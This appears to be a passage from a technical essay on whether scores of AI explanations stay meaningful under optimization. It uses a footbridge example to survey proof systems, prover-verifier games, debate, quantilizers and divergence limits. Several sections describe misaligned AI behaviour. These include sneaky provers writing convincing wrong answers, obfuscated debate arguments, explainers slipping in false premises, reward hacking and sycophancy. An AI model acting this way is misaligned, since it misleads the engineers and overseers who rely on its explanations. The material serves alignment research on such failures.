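Some claims take far more checks than others. Freivalds' check is efficient because a single wrong entry shows up in at least half of all possible checks. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements. If the schedule breaks only one of them, a randomly chosen check finds the problem 1% of the time. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, keeping the risk of false acceptance at 5% takes more than 300 passed checks. But she can also wrongly fail a true claim, which is guaranteed only a 12% chance of passing even 20 checks. A wrong damping value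 among 100 otherwise correct statements about the footbridge would be just as hard to find by random checking. The engineer can also follow her own suspicions, provided she fixes in advance how often she will check at random, but only the random checks contribute to the guarantee.

Questioning alone offers no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues also examined dialogues in which one language model challenged another's answers without any prescribed checks. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 6% to 9% of the wrong answers that the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet gave its own answers, and Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers without a revision but only 25% of the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same exam with answers from GPT-5.5, accepting 74% of the right ones and 37% of the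 wrong ones. Questioning apparently helps when the verifier knows enough to judge the replies, and the city can't assume that its engineer does.

### Paying for the truth

Rational proofs pay the prover in a way that makes lying unprofitable, instead of trying to catch a dishonest prover. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) describe a wizard, Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and wants as much money as possible, and a king, Arthur, who has little computing power and a limited budget. Arthur wants to know how many settings of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfy a logical formula. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, so he can't count them. He asks Merlin for the number, tries one random setting and pays Merlin according to whether it satisfies the formula.

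For the footbridge, suppose the city has a simulator that takes one pattern of crowd and wind and reports whether the deck sways too much. There are far too many patterns for the city to run, but the explainer can work out the share *t* that cause too much sway. It reports a share *p*, and the city then runs one random pattern. Let *b* be 1 if the deck sways too much and 0 if it doesn't. Azar and Micali's payment, halved so that it lies between 0 and 1, is

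*payment = 1 − (b − p)²*

This is a version of the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. If the true share is 0.3, the explainer can expect the following:

| Reported share | Payment if the deck sways too much | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

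The truth earns the most on average. In general, the average payment is

*1 − t(1 − t) − (p − t)²*

The explainer can influence only the last term, which is the square of its error. A weak explainer that estimates the share from ten simulations of its own loses 0.021 on average, and one that calculates the share exactly loses nothing. Stronger optimization therefore makes the report more accurate, because the explainer can raise its average payment only by reducing this error.

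A rule with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule, and small changes to the rule can destroy the property. Suppose the city instead paid *p* when the deck swayed too much and 1 − *p* when it didn't. The average payment would be 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is highest when the report is 0. A weak optimizer might still report something near 0.3, but a strong one would learn to report that the bridge never sways too much.

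The Brier payment works only if the explainer can't influence the random pattern and cares only about the payment. Reporting 0.31 instead of 0.30 lowers the payment by an average of 0.0001, and a training run would need thousands of simulated patterns to detect the difference reliably. An explainer with even a slight stake in getting the bridge approved would accept that loss. Chen, McCauley and Singh measure this weakness by the utility gap, which is *u* if a prover that leads the verifier to a wrong answer always loses at least 1/*u* of the budget. A small *u* therefore means that such a prover loses a large share of the budget. In their 2018 paper, they also show how to turn a rational proof into an ordinary interactive one. The verifier accepts with a probability equal to the payment, which separates true claims from false ones if their expected payments are far enough apart.

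A verifier can also question several provers separately and compare their answers, as police do with suspects. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. The 2015 paper proves that two provers and three rounds of messages can achieve everything a larger team could. If lies carry a heavy penalty, two such provers can settle more kinds of question than one, assuming that the problem classes PSPACE and NEXP are different, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

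Payment has the same weakness as matrix checking. If the simulator uses the wrong damping value, the explainer earns most by reporting what the simulator will show. Suppose the real share is 0.6 and the simulator gives 0.3. Reporting 0.3 then earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 0.6 earns 0.70, so optimization leads the explainer to misreport the bridge.

Arthur also learns very little. Azar and Micali point out that he receives only the answer and never verifies the calculation. Paying the explainer for the accuracy of the engineer's forecast would not change this. The explainer would do best by stating in one sentence that the share is 0.3, which is leakage even though it is true.

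Scoring rules can also make people's reports of their own competence more honest. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher retests only a few. Suppose everybody receives at least 0.5, except that anybody whose retest contradicts their report gets 0. If the teacher retests 44% of the students who report 0.9, a student who falsely reports 0.9 can expect about 0.5, the same as a student who admits to a low score. When the retest is noisy, Meir and colleagues use proper scoring rules so that honest reporting still gives the best expected score. A city with many engineers could run fewer exams this way, but an engineer whom the explainer has misled doesn't know that her competence is low.

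### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The result closest to explanation scoring comes from image classification. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, study a classifier, Arthur, who sees only a small part of each image. Merlin chooses a part to lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana chooses a part of the same image to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the part, and he may answer "Don't know!".

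Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can cheat. Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, and sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would soon classify every image correctly by treating the patches as a private code, although sea and sky are not evidence of either class. This is the same problem as leakage, and a high comprehension score can't reveal it.

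Morgana can exploit the code by sending Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes him answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to stop drawing conclusions from sea and sky. Merlin can then succeed only by sending something that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

Wäldchen and colleagues measure how informative Merlin's choices are by their precision. The precision of a part that Merlin sends is the share of all images containing it that belong to the same class as the original image. A patch of sea has a precision of 0.5 when the classes are equally common, and a part found only on boats has a precision of 1.

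The first guarantee, Theorem 2.7, assumes the best possible Morgana. An image counts as a failure if Merlin can't lead Arthur to the right class or Morgana can lead him to the wrong one. Let ε be the lowest failure rate that any Arthur could achieve with this Merlin. Then there is a set of images, making up at least a fraction 1 − ε of the total, within which every part that Merlin sends determines the class perfectly.

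The theorem guarantees this only within that set, and precision over the full collection can be much lower. Suppose one class contains six images with a single fish each and one image with six pieces of fruit. The other class contains six images with a single piece of fruit each and one image with all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second. This works on 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two, so ε is 1/7. But each fish and each piece of fruit appears once in each class, so its precision over the full collection is 0.5. Removing the two images with six objects raises the precision to 1.

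This quirk, called asymmetric feature correlation, occurs when a set of features is spread over many images in one class but concentrated in a few images in the other, so Morgana has few opportunities to exploit an uninformative feature. Its size, κ, is 6 in this example.

The second guarantee, Theorem 2.11, covers the full collection and imperfect players. Let ε_c be the highest rate, in either class, at which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur. Let ε_s be the highest rate at which Morgana gets the wrong one. B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The average precision of Merlin's choices is then at least

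*1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)*

The relative success rate, α, compares how often Morgana and Merlin convince Arthur. For each of the two classes, the calculation uses only images that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur of that class. The ratio for the class is Morgana's success rate at convincing Arthur of it on images from the other class, divided by Merlin's success rate on images that belong to it. The smaller of the two ratios is α.

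Suppose Merlin fails 5% of the time, Morgana succeeds 1% of the time and the classes are equally large. The guarantee then depends on κ/α:

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

The last value guarantees nothing, since uninformative features already have a precision of 0.5. A low success rate for Morgana is therefore reassuring only if she is about as good as Merlin at finding convincing features. An auditor who tests a powerful explainer with a weak adversary will measure high soundness but learn almost nothing about whether the explainer's features are informative.

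Arthur's ability doesn't appear in the formula. If he is weak, he will make more mistakes or answer "Don't know!" more often, but both error rates can be measured on test images. The guarantee depends more on the gap between the explainer and its adversary than on the gap between the explainer and the overseer.

Neither κ nor α is easy to measure on complex data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the largest number of features in one image. That limit is manageable for cutouts of a fixed size but grows exponentially if any set of pixels counts as a feature. They conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large κ, but leave the question open. The bound also requires test images with known classes.

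In one of their small experiments, they trained a classifier on census records to accept only men and penalized Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Merlin could show Arthur one entry from each record. They had first removed marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex, because Merlin could have used them as honest evidence for it. When the training ignored soundness, Merlin hid the reason by showing education for men and working hours for women. When it required soundness of at least 90%, he showed the person's sex despite a moderate penalty. A larger penalty stopped him, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the classifier no longer discriminated by sex.

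They also compared the bound with the measured precision on handwritten digits, separating 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s. When they treated κ and α as modest constants, the bound always stayed below the measured precision. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels and very loose when he could show only a few. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) has since applied the same three roles to higher-level concepts instead of pixels.

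In the footbridge case, Merlin could choose pages from the design file to help the engineer recognize a faulty bridge, and Morgana could choose pages from the same file to mislead her. But the theorems require every feature to be a real part of the input. An explainer that writes its own sentences can invent things, so the bounds don't cover ordinary explanations. High precision shows that a page is good evidence of a fault, but it doesn't show that the engineer knows why.

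### Training the prover and the verifier together

Prover-verifier games are meant to provide similar protection through training. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which training rewards the verifier for answering yes-or-no questions correctly and the prover for getting a "yes" whatever the truth is. Ideally, the verifier learns to accept only evidence that it can check.

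The result depends on who must commit to a strategy first. If the prover must, its best choice is to provide no information. Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes", and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". With an uninformative prover, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 each time, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. If the prover sends useful evidence, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 when it is true and 0.01 when it is false. The prover's average loss rises to 2.3 because the evidence exposes every false claim. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that nobody can tell what is true.

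If the verifier commits to a rule before the prover commits, and before either sees the question, it can choose a rule that only good evidence satisfies. The prover then does best by supplying such evidence whenever it exists. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes of this game are exactly those with perfect completeness and soundness, provided the verifier can apply such a rule. When both commit at the same time, a good protocol is still stable, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. The city should therefore set its rules for accepting an explanation before developers optimize the explainer, and should assume when choosing them that the explainer will exploit any weakness.

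In one experiment, a prover had to convince a verifier that an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. The verifier's rule held up even when the researchers froze the verifier and optimized the prover's messages against it. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. The task was tiny, but it is a direct example of a fixed test that withstood optimization because the verifier had trained against an opponent.

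Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried the idea on school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. They then alternated between training a small verifier to recognize correct solutions and training a large prover to write convincing solutions that were correct in a "helpful" role and incorrect in a "sneaky" one.

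After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as those from before training, although the solutions were now correct more often. However, the prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at 80%. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

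The same experiment tested provers rewarded only by the verifier's score. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to such attacks until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A weaker verifier therefore withstood considerable optimization, but this doesn't show that it would withstand every possible attack. A verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a similar prover can predict its mistakes more easily.

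Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that the verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the older method reached only 22.3%. The older method may have done badly partly because its prover wrote its proof without reasoning first. The models were small and old (Llama 2 and Qwen2), and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check.

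The division would suit the footbridge, where one system could analyse the bridge and another could explain the analysis. But both studies trained their models on problems with known answers. Kim and Lee's method penalizes an unusually convincing translation when the solver is wrong, so the developers must know when the solver is wrong.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate reduces the need for known answers by giving the judge a second strong system. If the explainer defends the footbridge, an opponent can point out that the damping value came from a heavier deck. The explainer might reply that the two decks are similar, and the opponent could cite a page that gives their weights. The engineer then has to read one page instead of checking the full calculation. In theory, debaters who keep narrowing their dispute this way let a limited judge settle questions far beyond the judge's own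 ability.

The theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in a false argument, but real debaters may be unable to. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many difficult subclaims. The opponent may know that one of them must be false but be unable to work out which, and so cannot refute the argument. Such obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. A protocol from 2024 prevents them by making the debaters write out the full argument in steps that the judge could check, but this loses most of the efficiency of debate.

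In the newer protocol, the prover divides its argument into subclaims and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate the flaw, the prover can't show that any estimate is wrong, so the estimator wins. An honest estimator can win this way with computing power comparable to the prover's.

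The drawback is that some true arguments fail. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold. If each is 99% likely and their errors are independent, the conclusion is only 37% likely. An estimator can defeat such an argument by slightly doubting every step. The prover therefore needs a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. For the footbridge, several independent measurements of the sway would be more stable than one long calculation. (The main theorem of an earlier version was wrong because of how stability was defined, and has since been corrected.) Only completeness depends on stability, so an unstable argument should lead to rejection, not false approval.

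The protocol still needs a judge who is reliable on the narrow questions that end a debate, and an estimator that the explainer can't outclass. The guarantees also assume the debaters use their best strategies, which training may not find.

### From a true claim to an overseer who understands it

These methods could each do part of the work for the footbridge:

| Method | What the city would need | What it could establish |
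|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | A precise claim and checks with a known chance of exposing an error | The arithmetic in the sway calculation is right |
| Rational proof | A sound simulator and an explainer that cares only about its payment | How often the simulated deck sways too much |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Past bridges with known faults and an adversary as capable as the explainer | Which pages are good evidence of a fault |
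| Prover-verifier game | Many solved cases for training | How well the verifier resists the attacks that developers tried |
| Debate | An equally capable opponent and an engineer who can judge narrow disputes | Whether the damping value suits this deck |

None of these tests shows that the engineer understands the bridge. She can check a matrix product without knowing what the matrices represent, and she can pick the winner of a debate after reading only one page of the file.

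Sometimes a verified claim is enough. If the city could state exactly what makes a footbridge acceptable and verify that this one qualifies, the engineer could sign without following the reasoning. But somebody has to decide what the claim includes, and omitting the source of the damping value would make the verification worthless. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn about formal claims that don't match the original question.

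To certify understanding, the city has to test it directly. The engineer becomes the prover, and she claims that she can answer questions about the bridge without help. An examiner draws questions at random after the explainer has finished, as in the tests that ran the explained system on new designs. The examiner doesn't know all the right answers, so after the engineer has answered alone, the explainer and an equally capable opponent debate each question, and the verdicts become the answer key. If the verdicts are wrong on at most 5% of the questions in the pool, her score will be within 5 percentage points of the share she actually answers correctly, apart from sampling error. If the city then chooses the explanation with the highest score, the engineer's true share of correct answers on the same pool will be at most 10 percentage points lower than with the best explanation available,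 again apart from sampling error.

An explainer that taught her the wrong damping value would no longer gain from it, since the opponent could expose the error when the question came up. The parts of this method are established, but nobody appears to have tested the combination on people. Its guarantee would depend on the debates being as accurate as the city assumes, and would cover only the questions in the pool. The opponent could help by adding questions, since it may know what the explainer left out and what the examiners wouldn't think to ask.

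The city could also give a second system Morgana's role. After the explanation, this system would try to persuade the engineer of a wrong conclusion about a bridge with a known fault, and she could answer that she doesn't know. An engineer who had only memorized the explainer's conclusions would probably be easier to mislead than one who could work out for herself why the deck sways. The precision theorem wouldn't apply, because this adversary could make things up, but its practical lesson would still hold. The engineer's resistance would be little evidence that she understood unless the second system was about as persuasive as the explainer.

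## Whether limiting optimization keeps the score meaningful

Debates, adversaries and random questions would take time and money that the city may not have for every footbridge. A quicker and cheaper option is to accept an imperfect quiz and optimize the explainer only weakly against it. On this view, comprehension scores work because developers hardly optimize for them, and they will keep working as long as nobody optimizes much harder.

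### How far selection can raise a small risk

Call an explanation misleading if it passes the test but leaves the engineer with a false belief that matters for her decision. Suppose a fraction p of the explainer's drafts are misleading, and the city delivers the highest-scoring of n independent drafts. The winner can be misleading only if the batch contains at least one misleading draft. The chance that it contains none is (1 − p)^n, so

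*probability of delivering a misleading explanation ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np*

The simpler limit, np, holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Both limits hold for any quiz, even one on which every misleading text gets full marks.

| Share of misleading drafts (p) | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 1% | 9.5% |
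| 0.001 | 1.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 63% | over 99.9% |

To use the bound, the city needs an estimate of p. If reviewers check m random drafts and find none misleading, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/m. After 200 clean drafts, p could still be 1.5%, and best-of-16 could then mislead the engineer 21% of the time. Showing that best-of-100 would mislead the engineer less than 1% of the time would take about 30,000 clean drafts, each checked by someone who can recognize a misleading one.

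In a paper that MIRI announced in 2015, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, agents that stop short of maximizing their score. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 0.1, the city would deliver a random draft from the best tenth. Any text is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so if the base probability of a misleading explanation is p, the risk is at most p/q. For q = 0.01 and p = 0.0001, that limit is 1%, the same as for best-of-100.

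Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of what the score fails to capture. Suppose the quiz never understates understanding, and overstates it by k on average over the base distribution. The explanations that a quantilizer delivers then produce average understanding of at least

*their average score − k/q*

If k is 0.002, the loss is at most 0.02 for q = 0.1 and 0.2 for q = 0.01. When nothing more is known about where the errors lie, some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy.

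The guarantee weakens quickly if the quiz can also underrate drafts, because underrated drafts can cancel out overrated ones in the average and hide them. If the quiz can understate understanding by up to 0.05, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could lose a further 0.45. Carey proves that if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps any guarantee.

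Carey also tried the method on three simple computer games with flawed rewards. In one, an agent rewarded for moving a car to the right parked it on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. Full optimizers exploited the flaw in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. A strict quantilizer (q = 0.01) did much better than plain imitation of human players in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. These quantilizers were approximations, trained on the players' best attempts. Quantilizing its explanations would protect a city from the worst results of hard optimization, but the city might gain little over a random draft.

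### What a small divergence permits

Reinforcement learning has no batch size, so developers limit it by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of best-of-n can be calculated from the winner's rank. Let u be the share of the base distribution that the winner outscores. For a random draft, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so its density is 1. For the winner, the density is n × u^(n − 1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the winner, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). Since ln u averages −1/n for the winner, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 drafts. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If an explainer can write only two texts, each half the time, the true divergence never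 exceeds 0.69, however many drafts it writes. The formula is accurate when a batch is unlikely to contain the same text twice, as with pages of prose.

Two methods with the same divergence can carry very different risks. Raising the share of misleading explanations from p to P takes a divergence of at least

*P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p))*

With p = 0.0001, a training run limited to a divergence of 3.6 can raise the share to 47%. Best-of-100 has the same divergence but can't raise the share above 1%. The divergence is an average, so a training run could use all of its allowed divergence on one rare kind of text, whereas best-of-n can make any text at most n times as likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for best-of-n on Rényi divergences, stricter measures that put more weight on the texts whose probability rises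 most. The limit on the strictest of these is ln n, the logarithm of that same factor of n. A city that wants this protection from a trained explainer would have to limit the largest increase in probability as well as the average divergence.

Training runs often go well beyond a divergence of 3.6. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach a divergence of about 10 before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n would need about 60,000 drafts to reach the same divergence. A divergence of 10 is enough to make an explainer always do what it originally did once in 22,000 drafts. Quality usually held up to that point, which suggests that training seldom turns a rare bad behavior into a constant one, but a limit on divergence doesn't prevent it.

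In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) strictly limited optimization, but the score still stopped being meaningful. They trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. A copy of the model without this training played the student. The teacher's divergence was capped at 10 or 20 over the whole conversation. With the cap at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning half marks every time.

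The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. When an older OpenAI model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the one with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases, and over the one with a budget of 10 in 85%.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations the base model learned from had a teacher who kept answering with silence. But a model that imitates people from limited data must leave some probability on simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and reinforcement learning can amplify that behaviour. The trained teacher therefore stayed close to the base model while behaving unlike the people that model imitated. An explainer could do the same by introducing one false premise, such as an early remark that the footbridge's damping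 value is standard for this type of deck. The remark would add to the divergence from the base model, but everything after it would follow naturally, so in a long explanation the divergence per word would be tiny.

More training data may not help much. In an idealized setting, Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe budget grows extremely slowly as the imitator's training data increases. They propose a base model that requests help whenever plausible predictions of the person's behaviour disagree. With high probability, such a model never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a limit on divergence from the model also limits divergence from the person. They had no practical way to compute this model.

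Ordinary divergence limits do work against text that the base model would almost never write. Kwa and colleagues used an automatic search to find strings that a reward model overrated. For a model to produce the best of these strings 1% of the time, it would have needed a divergence of more than 13, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. A fluent but false account of the sway calculation is much more dangerous, because the base model is much more likely to write it.

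### Stopping before understanding falls

Another way to limit optimization is to stop training at the right moment. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric picture, in which policies are the points of a solid and each reward is a direction. Each time the optimizer reaches a face and has to slide along it, it turns further from the score's direction. Eventually, further training may reduce understanding while the score still rises slowly.

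Let θ be the largest possible angle between score and understanding, and φ the angle between the score and the optimizer's current path. In the worst case these angles add up, so understanding can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90°. The score rises in proportion to the cosine of φ, which gives a condition that developers can check without knowing the true direction of understanding:

*current gain in score per unit of distance ≥ sin θ × the gain with nothing in the way*

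Training stops when this condition fails. If θ is 30°, it stops once the score rises less than half as fast as it would on an unobstructed path. If θ is 10°, it can continue until the score rises only 17% as fast as on that path.

The true reward can't decline before this point if it lies within the angle θ. If the optimizer's rate of gain falls steadily, the rule also picks the point on the path with the best worst case. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any candidate for the true reward might fall, although almost all the others would still be rising. If developers underestimate θ, they may lose as much as if they had never stopped early.

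The angle θ is hard to estimate for explanations. In a one-step choice between texts, its cosine is the correlation between score and understanding over every text the explainer could write, with each text counted equally. An angle of 30° corresponds to a correlation of 0.87. The city's validation study measures a different correlation, because it samples texts in proportion to how often the explainer writes them, so a rare kind of text with a large error barely affects the result. No practical study could sample all possible texts equally, because almost all of them are gibberish.

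### Selecting less greedily

Developers can measure where selection starts to do harm. Khalaf and colleagues proved that under best-of-n, average true quality has at most one turning point as the number of drafts increases. They use this result to find the best setting from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. Their method can choose the number of drafts, or keep that number fixed and adjust how strongly selection favours high scores. In this second version, called soft best-of-n, the chance of picking a draft is proportional to *e* raised to the power λ × score, where λ is the adjustable strength.

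One test used 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt, with the relation between proxy and true score reversed among the top 5%. With about 50 or more drafts, a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than always taking the draft with the highest proxy score. When the proxy conflicted with the true score across the whole range, the best setting was no selection at all. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends the approach to a weighted combination of models, with weights tuned on a small calibration sample. For the footbridge, each calibration point would require an engineer to read an explanation and then work on a new bridge alone, and a small sample could miss rare defects.

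Huang, Block and colleagues warn in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that developers may be unable to find the turning point for an individual question. They prove that the loss from best-of-n can grow roughly as the typical error on base drafts times the square root of n. If the typical error is 0.01, the loss can reach about 0.1 with 100 drafts and about 1, the whole scale, with 10,000.

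Their alternative considers only drafts that score above a threshold, set by a parameter called β, and weights each draft in proportion to how far it exceeds that threshold. If scores run from 0 to 1, no draft becomes more than about 1/β times as likely, so β = 0.1 allows a factor of around ten however many drafts the explainer writes. Selecting from more drafts therefore cannot push average quality below a fixed floor. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n, but rose and levelled off with the new method. The ideal β depends on the score's error and on how often the base model writes good answers, and the city would not know either exactly.

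*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual penalty on divergence slows training and that recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. So the city can't assume that optimization will stay weak by default.

Ackermann and colleagues steer the model away from steep parts of the reward without limiting how far it moves. They argue that many exploits are sharp peaks, where a small change to the answer would lose the high score. For example, a judge might accept a wrong answer only because of its exact formatting. In one experiment with a small model and an AI judge, true performance on mathematics problems collapsed as the reward became steeper. Penalizing steepness prevented the collapse, and in their experiments it generally worked better than penalizing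 divergence.

The penalty removes fragile errors, but Ackermann and colleagues don't show that it avoids regions where the reward is flat and wrong. If the engineer would believe a false account of the damping in almost any wording, small changes to the text wouldn't lower the account's score, so the penalty wouldn't detect the error.

A more targeted approach limits the unwanted behaviour itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a rule under which a trained model may flatter its users no more often than the base model did, while otherwise staying as close as possible to the optimized model. Applied to misleading explanations, the same rule would cap their share at p. But it would require a way to recognize them, and it would not lower p. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* makes the related point that weaker optimization can't repair an unreliable reward.

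### When the explainer becomes more capable

If the city replaces its explainer with a more capable one and keeps the same quiz and batches of 100 drafts, the divergence from the new base distribution is still 3.6. But if p has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, the possible risk has risen from 1% to 63%. No measure of optimization pressure will show this increase, so a small divergence implies a small risk only if the base distribution was already safe.

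A more capable explainer might start with a lower p because it makes fewer mistakes about bridges, or with a higher p because its developers have probably already trained it on people's approval. In the study by Wen and colleagues, such training made people approve more wrong answers. The city's base distribution would then already reflect earlier optimization that its divergence figure leaves out. The city would have to measure p again for each new system.

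That measurement also becomes harder as the explainer improves. If reviewers recognize only one misleading draft in ten, 30,000 apparently clean drafts show only that p is below 0.001, and best-of-100 could still mislead the engineer 9.5% of the time. If reviewers can't recognize some kind of misleading explanation at all, checking more drafts won't reveal it. The argument that weak optimization is safe therefore depends on having someone who can judge explanations reliably, but the comprehension score was meant to substitute for such a person.

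The harm can grow even if p stays the same. A 1% chance of misleading one engineer about one footbridge may be acceptable, but a more capable system might write the explanation behind a national design code, where a 1% chance of error could affect every bridge built to that code.

Repeated weak optimization adds up as well. Suppose developers train each new explainer to imitate the best-of-16 results of the previous one. If every misleading text outscores every honest one, the misleading share grows from 0.01% to 0.16%, then 2.5%, then 34% after three rounds, even though each explainer has a divergence of only 1.8 from the one before. Resetting the reference model isn't always harmful, and Ackermann and colleagues found that doing so periodically led to a more accurate reward. But after a reset, the penalty no longer limits how far the explainer can move from the version the city checked.

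### What still leaks through when nobody trains on the score

Developers could avoid the problem of weak optimization by keeping the comprehension score out of training and using it only to measure how well the explainer explains. The explainer would then get no direct signal about what raises the score. But if developers build 20 versions and release the one with the best score, they are doing best-of-20 selection on whole systems. If 5% of such versions systematically mislead, the chance that the released one does is up to 64%, and it will write every explanation the city receives. Choosing prompts, training data or settings by score has the same effect, even if each developer thinks of the score as only a measurement.

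Fresh questions keep the explainer from preparing its reader for particular answers, and retesting the winner on a new set removes the luck that helped it win. If developers compare 100 equally good systems on the same 50 questions, luck alone can put the winner's score about 18 percentage points above its true level on average.

However, rotating the questions doesn't remove errors that every version of the test shares, such as the examiners' belief in the wrong damping value. Developers who select explainers by score will keep one that teaches that value. Retired questions also reveal the examiners' habits, so developers can favour systems that suit those habits without seeing any future questions. Rotation therefore works best when the question writers and their methods change too.

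Using several different test-takers makes it harder to exploit one reader's weaknesses. If each of three readers would fall for 10% of misleading texts, independently of the others, only one such text in 1,000 would deceive all three. According to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, enough independent evaluations could even smooth out heavy-tailed errors, but real independence is very hard to achieve. Language models are trained on much the same text, and engineers learn from much the same textbooks. If 5% of misleading texts exploit a blind spot that everybody shares, at least 5% will deceive every reader, however many are added, and selection will favour those texts.

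Evidence from reward models supports this. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), concluded that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. How the scores are combined also matters, and *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the exploits that arise from it. If scores are averaged, an explainer can make up for confusing one reader by coaching another. Using the lowest score prevents this, but one unusually weak reader could then determine which systems are kept. Correcting known weaknesses one at a time is not enough either, because fixing a single bias redirects optimization towards others, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes.

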